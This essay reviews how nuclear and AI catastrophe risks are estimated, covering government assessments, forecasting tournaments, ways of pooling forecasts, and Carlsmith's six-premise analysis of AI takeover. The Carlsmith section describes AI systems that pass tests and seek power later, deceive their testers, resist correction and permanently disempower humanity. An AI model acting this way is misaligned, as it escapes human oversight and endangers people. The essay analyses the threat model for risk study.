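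Vivid scenarios can also distort judgement. People tend to find a detailed story more believable, even though each added detail makes it less probable, since more things have to be true.

A game-theoretic model covers only the moves that its author has listed, so analysts need war games and red teams to extend the list. They can then use the model to check whether an opponent would have any reason to make a particular move. Using both methods would not produce a yearly probability of nuclear war, because neither shows how often the crisis at the start of the game will occur.

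### How the government assessed the risk

In the second phase, the committee found many analyses of particular questions and few of the overall risk. The Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear terrorism, with a model that generates millions of scenarios. For nuclear war, the main example was Strategic Command's qualitative assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure", which covers each nuclear-armed adversary and changes daily. The head of Strategic Command summarises it every week for the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials briefed the president on it at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis.

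The assessment omits several routes to nuclear war. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's planning documents restrict it to threats from nuclear-armed adversaries to vital American interests, which excludes minor conflicts and inadvertent or accidental launches. It therefore also excludes false alarms, the sole subject of Barrett and colleagues' model. The Pentagon's models of consequences concentrated on immediate military effects such as blast and left out political, economic and social effects. Its modellers said that nobody had required them to include these.

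Most officials who made nuclear strategy relied on intelligence reports and their own judgement. This is quick in a crisis, but it leaves a serious gap because American intelligence agencies, under long-standing oversight rules, do not analyse how adversaries interact with American plans. Their reports describe what an opponent wants and can do, but what the opponent chooses depends partly on what Washington does. The National Academies conclude that analysing the risk of deterrence failing requires analysing likely American choices too. Officials who plan only for the worst or the most likely case can also miss rare paths to disaster.

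The committee recommended that Strategic Command share its assessment more widely within the government, so that others could criticise and improve it. Other agencies had either dismissed both this assessment and the one for terrorism or not known about them. The committee also called for a permanent interagency capability to analyse how nuclear weapons might come to be used, and suggested a shared set of scenarios as an early step. It noted that senior officials rarely took part in war games involving nuclear weapons, which makes confusion more likely in a real crisis.

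For structuring an analysis, the review recommended starting from the decision it should inform, looking for a wide range of options and outcomes, showing how events depend on one another, letting the risks change over time, and opening the work to independent review. Analysts should separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, because only the first kind might justify gathering more intelligence before deciding. More information can also increase uncertainty, for example by revealing a new way for a system to fail.

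Presentation can change a decision even when the numbers stay the same. In one experiment, clinicians who read that 1 in 10 patients similar to a certain man would become violent were less willing to release him than clinicians who read "10 percent". The choice of measure also matters. Over one period, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners, because each miner was producing more. The National Academies also warn that people may trust a precise estimate more than a range, which tempts analysts to hide uncertainty when the decision maker most needs to know about it. They suggest testing different wordings on the intended audience.

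### Is a probability of nuclear war worth stating?

The 2023 report calls the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear", given the uncertainties and decision makers' different attitudes to risk. One can make a stronger case against stating a probability. Published estimates run from about one in ten thousand to several percent a year, so advocates of almost any policy can find a figure to suit them. Much of the uncertainty is about choices that governments have yet to make, and those choices depend on the policies the estimate is meant to inform. There may be no single probability to discover, but a published number would look authoritative. On this view, officials need to know which measures reduce the risk, and they can compare measures without knowing the total.

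The reply is that nuclear policy already depends on such probabilities. Scouras observes that the arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear forces both depend heavily on the judgement that deterrence is unreliable. Baum's formula for the trade-off between deliberate and mistaken attacks shows that setting alert levels involves a similar judgement. If both kinds of war would be equally harmful, a government that keeps its missiles on high alert is in effect assuming that lowering the alert would increase the risk of a deliberate attack more than it would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, while a government that lowers the alert is assuming the opposite.

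Comparing measures still requires estimates of the size of the risks. For example, a measure might halve the risk of mistaken war but raise the risk of deliberate war by a fifth. The yearly risks below are invented.

| Mistaken war | Deliberate war | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.65% |

Both rows have the same relative effects and the same starting total, but the measure reduces the overall risk in one row and increases it in the other. The National Academies concede that calculating a relative risk generally requires an absolute risk to start from.

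The reply shows that officials have to judge probabilities, but not that anyone can do so accurately. Hellman argues that even a range covering a factor of a hundred can be useful for policy. Such a range may be enough to reject the view that nuclear war is practically impossible, but it is far too wide for setting alert levels. That decision depends less on the total probability of nuclear war than on how it divides between mistaken and deliberate war. Analysts would do better to give a range for each route to war that a decision affects than one figure for nuclear war as a whole. Officials who favour high alert would then have to say how likely they think a surprise attack is, and others could challenge their estimate.

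## Asking forecasters and experts for probabilities

Almost every estimate of nuclear risk so far has included a probability that the analyst judged, such as the chance that a president acts on a false alarm. For advanced AI, nearly every input is a judgement. Some researchers therefore use expert elicitation with many participants, so that the result doesn't depend on one author's judgement. The largest such effort for global catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022.

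The tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or two. The other 80 were experts, including 32 on AI and 12 on nuclear weapons.

### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, compared their reasons and revised their forecasts. In the third stage FRI mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Some of the 172 questions could be answered within two years, while others were about 2100.

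Paying people for accuracy works for short-term questions but not for questions about 2100, because participants would have to wait most of a lifetime for the money, and nobody could collect it for correctly predicting human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament also paid bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

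The second bonus is based on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Two groups work separately on the same question, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to look hard for the right answer does best by looking for it too. However, the method also rewards people for matching a shared mistake. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecast separately from their prediction of everyone else's, so nobody had to hide an unusual opinion to earn the bonus.

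The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The experts in each row specialise in that risk.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% | 5.7 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
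| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the specialists' medians were higher for AI. The nuclear medians are equivalent to about 0.05% a year for superforecasters and 0.11% for specialists. Both are much lower than Hellman's 1%, but they are for a war that kills about 800 million people.

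In its account of the nuclear results, the Forecasting Research Institute reports less disagreement about nuclear weapons than about AI. That is true in percentage points. As a ratio, however, the two groups differed about as much over nuclear extinction as over extinction caused by AI. Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure above it shows roughly where they disagreed. For nuclear weapons, superforecasters gave a catastrophe about a 2% chance of killing everyone and experts about 7%. For AI, the chances were 18% and 25%. So the dispute about AI was mostly over whether a catastrophe will happen at all, and the dispute about nuclear extinction was more over what would happen afterwards. (Dividing one median by another is only approximate, and with 13 people answering as nuclear experts, one or two could have shifted the result.)

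The teams' written reasons fit this reading. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. They also disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes since 1945, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity, but some counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and found one or two in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

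### Why months of argument barely narrowed the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to do so. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

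The overestimate suggests bias. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous after 2040 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

Some causes were more mundane. In comments on the FRI announcement, one participant recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been participating for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Another said he usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it arrived. Most of the dozen people on his team used anonymous usernames. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

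There was also little evidence that could have changed anyone's mind. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. By Bayes' theorem, an event that moved a sceptic from 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 830) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. The two sides also expected much the same events in the near future, so seeing those events happen would not settle their disagreement.

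FRI also found that participants who gave high probabilities for AI risks tended to give high probabilities for risks from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. The evidence on these three dangers has little in common, so participants may disagree because of broader beliefs about how fragile civilisation is or how likely unprecedented events are. An argument about AI alone wouldn't change those beliefs.

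### The questions that have come due

By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of college graduates. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

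Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
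| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss every one. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by 65 to one. A single row favours the experts by between two and four to one, and the combined evidence probably favours them by a ratio closer to that than to 65 to one.

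The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' larger error on this question helps to explain why the groups were equally accurate overall.

More recent surveys show that the problem with AI has continued. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would be better than nearly all professionals in every mainly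 non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters had been more doubtful than experts in 2022, when they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that such general AI exists, while experts gave 9%.

### What short-run accuracy shows about 2100

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Luck strongly affects scores on so few questions, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero even if a real one exists.

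The questions were also a poor test of the ability to judge the risk of an unprecedented disaster. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a rule that always predicts no change did well. The same rule would give human extinction a probability of zero every year, even in the year it happened.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. This is the closest thing to a direct test of long-range judgement, and it covers about 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects, but forecasters could learn from several past cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and there are no past cases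 of AI catastrophe.

The underestimates of AI progress matter for the forecasts of catastrophe, at least for people whose low figures depended on slow progress. Suppose two forecasters both give AI catastrophe a 2% chance. The first is certain that progress will be fast and thinks the risk is still 2%. The second gives fast progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring a 20% risk. If progress turns out to be fast, the first forecaster should stay at 2% and the second should go to 20%. The tournament's medians don't distinguish between these two forecasters. In a 2026 wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity. It also had forecasters answer many of the wave's questions under stated scenarios of AI progress. Using scenarios is a better design because it separates disagreement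 about the speed of progress from disagreement about the danger.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

FRI's largest nuclear study had many more specialists than the tournament. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. These are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year over roughly twenty years. The median in a sample of the American public was 10%.

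Superforecasters gave a lower probability of nuclear catastrophe in this study than in the tournament, even though this study counts a much milder war as a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In this study, in 2024, the median was 1% for a war killing about one-eightieth as many people by 2045. The shorter period explains only part of the difference. The participants were not all the same people, and opinions may have changed in two years, but the answers seem to have depended little on the size of the war in the question.

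The study also asked how particular events would change the forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. Futures in which China invades therefore contribute 2.5 percentage points (25% × 10%), half of the total risk. The other 2.5 points come from the remaining 75% of futures, so the expert should lower the forecast to about 3.3% if 2030 passes without an invasion. Conditional forecasts are useful because others can check whether people revise their views as they said they would.

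Williams and colleagues then asked about six policies, of which participants favoured two. One is a secure communications network between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks. The other is a set of "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways its own weapons could go off by accident or mistake.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
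|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk from the crisis network | 25% | 15% |
| Cut in risk from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Cut in risk from all six policies | 50% | 42% |
| Chance that states set up the network | 15% | 10% |
| The same chance with $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |

If the two favoured policies worked independently, they would together cut the risk by 40% on the experts' figures (0.75 × 0.80 = 60% remaining). The other four together would then add only ten percentage points to that, either because the experts expected little from them or because they thought the policies overlap.

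The two groups roughly agree about the relative effect of the policies but differ greatly about the absolute effect. On the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the network raises the chance of setting it up by 10 percentage points, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.25 × 5%, or about 0.13 percentage points. On the superforecasters' figures, the reduction is about 0.01 percentage points, a tenth as much.

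These estimates may also overstate the policies' effects. Participants estimated the risk in a world where governments have adopted the policy. Governments that can agree on a shared crisis network are probably already on better terms, so part of the lower risk in that world would come from whatever made the agreement possible. Isolating the effect of the policy itself requires asking how much it would help if relations stayed as bad as they are now.

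### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

An older alternative to the tournament is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their numbers, and the process repeats for two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful person from dominating. But people tend to move towards the middle answer simply because it is the middle, so agreement after three rounds may reflect conformity.

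Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. The organiser mixes in test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall inside the range about 18 times. If it does so only 10 times, the expert's ranges are far too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts. Cooke's method gives such an expert almost no weight. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight, which discourages experts from giving ranges too wide to be useful.

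Weighting people's forecasts by performance requires test questions that call on the same skill as the real question. A volcanologist can answer test questions about past eruptions. For AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is something like the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The two groups scored about the same on those, so weighting them by performance would barely change the disagreement.

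### Three ways to pool the same answers

The organiser still has to combine many answers into one. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. To take the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/999, 1/99 and 1/4. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which converts back to a probability of 1.3%.

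The table shows what happens when one forecaster changes their mind.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The highest forecast almost determines the arithmetic mean, and the lowest hardly affects it. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, and a single minute probability can pull it down a long way. The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are. In the first row, the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of seven, which is about as much as superforecasters and experts differ in the probability they give to extinction caused by AI.

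The effect can be even larger with real answers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million. The arithmetic mean of the two extremes is 0.01%, and the geometric mean is a thousand times smaller.

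The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If everyone is making a noisy estimate from the same evidence, the median and the geometric mean of odds are sensible because they limit the effect of extreme errors. If people hold rival theories and only one is right, someone who can't tell which should take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. The dispute about AI looks more like the second case. A reader who thinks the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right should put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at about 1.7%, more than four times the superforecasters' median. However, whoever selects the participants can raise an arithmetic mean considerably by including a few people who give high probabilities, so a published average should come with the individual answers.

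Pooling forecasts improves accuracy on ordinary questions. FRI reports that the median of all forecasts in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. Some organisers also "extremise" the pooled figure by moving it away from 50%. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious, which makes the average too cautious as well. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that in the American intelligence tournament that first identified superforecasters, the best results came from extremised forecasts of small teams, with more weight on people who had good records and updated often. These forecasts beat the combined forecasts of all participants by about 10%.

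Extremising is risky for very small probabilities. A common version raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the pooled 1.3% becomes 0.16%. Too few questions about catastrophes have resolved to check whether that adjustment is right, whereas an organiser can use hundreds of resolved questions to check whether 70% should have been 80%.

### Percentages and odds

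The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than any pooling rule. Alongside the tournament, FRI asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

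One explanation is that most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely writes 1% or 2%. The examples may also have lowered the answers, since the follow-up introduced them together with the new format. A commenter on the FRI announcement proposed testing this by giving the probabilities of the same rare events as percentages. Either way, neither median is good evidence of what the graduates believed. They apparently thought extinction very unlikely and had no particular number in mind.

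An FRI employee who joined that discussion expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most experts had already formed a view. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only ten, their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI would fall to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

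Readers of the results can also misjudge small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for risks below 1%, but warns against using "1 in X" for comparisons, because some people see the larger number and think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. A fixed denominator avoids this mistake. For example, the two medians for extinction caused by AI can be written as 38 in 10,000 and 300 in 10,000.

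### Who counts as an expert

People who think a risk is large are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a survey of specialists tends to produce a high figure even if each of them reasons well. To recruit experts for the 2022 tournament, FRI contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It chose the most qualified of several hundred volunteers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, and those who remained were probably the most interested in the subject.

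Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned their reputation on questions about the near future, where it is usually right to predict that nothing dramatic will happen. That habit may have made their forecasts of AI progress worse.

For its later AI panel, FRI tried to recruit the people policymakers and business leaders "would be most inclined to consult", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. This approach reduces the influence of any one movement, but it selects for reputation, and well-known people can make the same mistake.

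Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most participants in their nuclear study lived in the United States or Western Europe, with a fair number in South Asia and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. They asked about five possible conflicts, and in four of them at least one side comes from a region with very few participants. Much of the risk depends on what leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang would do in a crisis, and people with inside knowledge of those governments might have answered differently.

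### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now also make forecasts. They usually combine a language model with software so that the system can search the web, read the results and produce a probability. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, scores on forecasting tests rise by about 0.9 points a month with newer models, and good surrounding software raises scores by as much as about nine months of that progress. In an autumn 2025 competition, 86% of the winning systems combined several forecasts.

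In February 2026 FRI published a survey on when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions whose answers are not yet known. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's summary gave a very different impression from the full report, and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

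Even an AI system that beats every human on such tests would have the same problem as the superforecasters, because the tests only include questions that will be answered soon. Some techniques that raise test scores would also make estimates of small risks less accurate. For example, the review recommends capping, which keeps forecasts away from 0% and 100% so that one confident mistake can't ruin a score, but a system with a floor of 2% would give 2% for a risk of one in ten thousand.

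The systems' answers would also not be independent of the human ones. Language models learn from text that includes the published estimates, and the search software can find the rest. If ten models all put AI catastrophe at around 5%, their answers may just reflect the surveys. Models are more useful for testing the questions. An analyst can cheaply ask a model the same question hundreds of times, varying the format (percentages or odds) and the death toll (10 million or 800 million), to see whether the answers are consistent.

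## Multiplying the steps to an AI takeover

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave one number for each kind of AI catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split this scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

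| Premise | In plain words | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | by 2070 people can afford to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | people have strong reasons to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment | systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
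| 4. Damage | some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment | this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Very capable" means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A system could meet this definition and still be worse than people at many other tasks.

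The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system whose goals differ from what its designers wanted has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop people from correcting it. Developers choose systems by their behavior in tests and don't directly control or understand the systems' goals, so a system could pass the tests and seek power later.

Carlsmith still gave the alignment premise less than an even chance because training might remove most of these tendencies, tests should catch many of the rest, and only a system with fairly long-term goals has a reason to deceive its testers. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar one. He gave the disempowerment premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control.

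Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. The result ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no published account of which inputs had changed. More confidence in rapid progress can't fully explain the revision, because setting the first two premises to 100% gives only 9.9%. Carlsmith must also have raised a later premise or given more weight to routes that the premises leave out.

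### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve outside reviewers commented on the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their medians from May 2023. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's original figures and those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

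| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | 65% | 80% | 75% | 30% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 15% | 75% |
| 4. Damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 44% |
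| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 65% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, which on its own would double his estimate. But they thought the last three less likely, which cuts it by a factor of about 50, including a factor of eight from the disempowerment premise alone.

Nine of the outside reviewers gave figures for all six premises, and no single premise explains most of the spread in their estimates. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, alignment and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation among eight of the nine, and timing accounts for a fifth. Including the ninth, Thorstad, whose much smaller figures dominate the result, raises alignment's share to nearly half and disempowerment's to more than a third. Disempowerment matters most consistently, because it is at or near the top in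 every comparison.

The reviewers based their disempowerment figures mostly on whether people could recover from a serious failure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put disempowerment at 20%, thought correction would be fairly easy in a world with many competing AI systems, good cybersecurity and control over computing power. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there might be no warning. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith answered that an AI disaster with 50 million deaths would bring research bans and intense international cooperation, and pointed to the reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But he agreed that the damage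 and disempowerment premises might be more closely linked than his 40% estimate implied.

The catastrophe premise differs from the others because whether a future run by AI systems would be a disaster depends partly on one's values. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. Replacing it with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his. He found their written arguments largely unpersuasive, but their lower figure made him somewhat more sceptical of his own.

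The estimated risk also depends on the deadline. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that human-level general AI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, more than twice their figure for 2070.

### The multiple-stage objection

Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more, and blamed part of the gap on Carlsmith's method. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability somewhere near one half. With n steps, the product is then about

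1/2ⁿ,

which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. On this account the length of the list largely determines the answer. Critics call the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's first campaign, which split Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and gave him very little chance. But a candidate who gets through the early stages is probably a better campaigner than people thought, which raises his chances at every later stage.

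An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the world is either dangerous or safe, with equal probability. In a dangerous world each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in a safe world each has a 30% chance. The first step then has a 60% chance. If it happens, the world is more likely to be dangerous, so the chance of the second step rises to 75%. The same reasoning gives 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% for the remaining steps. Multiplying all six probabilities gives 27%. A forecaster who forgets to update and uses 60% for every step gets 4.7%.

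The other half of the objection is that a list of premises describes only one route. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody wanted to use it. Carlsmith accepted that his product is a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two to it. In his replies to Soares, he doubted that such routes account for anywhere near half the total risk.

Carlsmith did not accept that the remedy is to stop splitting claims up. A prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them does require several unlikely events, and a forecaster who judges it as a whole may miss this. He thought forecasters should choose premises that correspond to real uncertainties and make any links between them explicit. As a check, he also tried using three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak test, since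 he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, which gave about a 95% chance that humanity survives. Soares replied that this version has the same bias, because humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. He offered the opposite structure, in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might well survive even if not all three conditions were met. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion whose participants found Carlsmith's structure biased towards optimism but also rejected simply switching to the pessimistic one.

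One can test part of the objection by comparing people's multiplied answers with the overall probability they give.

| | Product of the steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% |
| 42 people surveyed by Bates | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

Bates asked about catastrophe at any date, assuming that human-level AI is built, so his figures are not comparable with the others. The product is lower than the direct estimate each time, as the objection predicts, but the gap ranges from a quarter to a factor of five. The superforecasters' gap may be partly due to the use of medians, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. For Bates's respondents, the bias seems real but much smaller than the disagreement about the premises. The comparison can't show whether the direct estimates are any more accurate.

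### When every input is a range

Bates used the same six-step structure to argue that the risk is lower than most people think. He treated each input as a range of possible values and looked at how the product is distributed.

To illustrate his point with the earlier figures, suppose each of the six inputs is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, but now independently of the others. The product then depends on how many inputs are 90%.

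| High inputs | Product | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 1.6% |

The median is 2.0% and the mean is 4.7%, which equals the product of the six averages. Two thirds of the cases fall below the mean. Cases with five or six high inputs make up a ninth of the total but contribute more than half of the mean. One low input is enough to make the product small, so the product is large only when nearly all the inputs are high.

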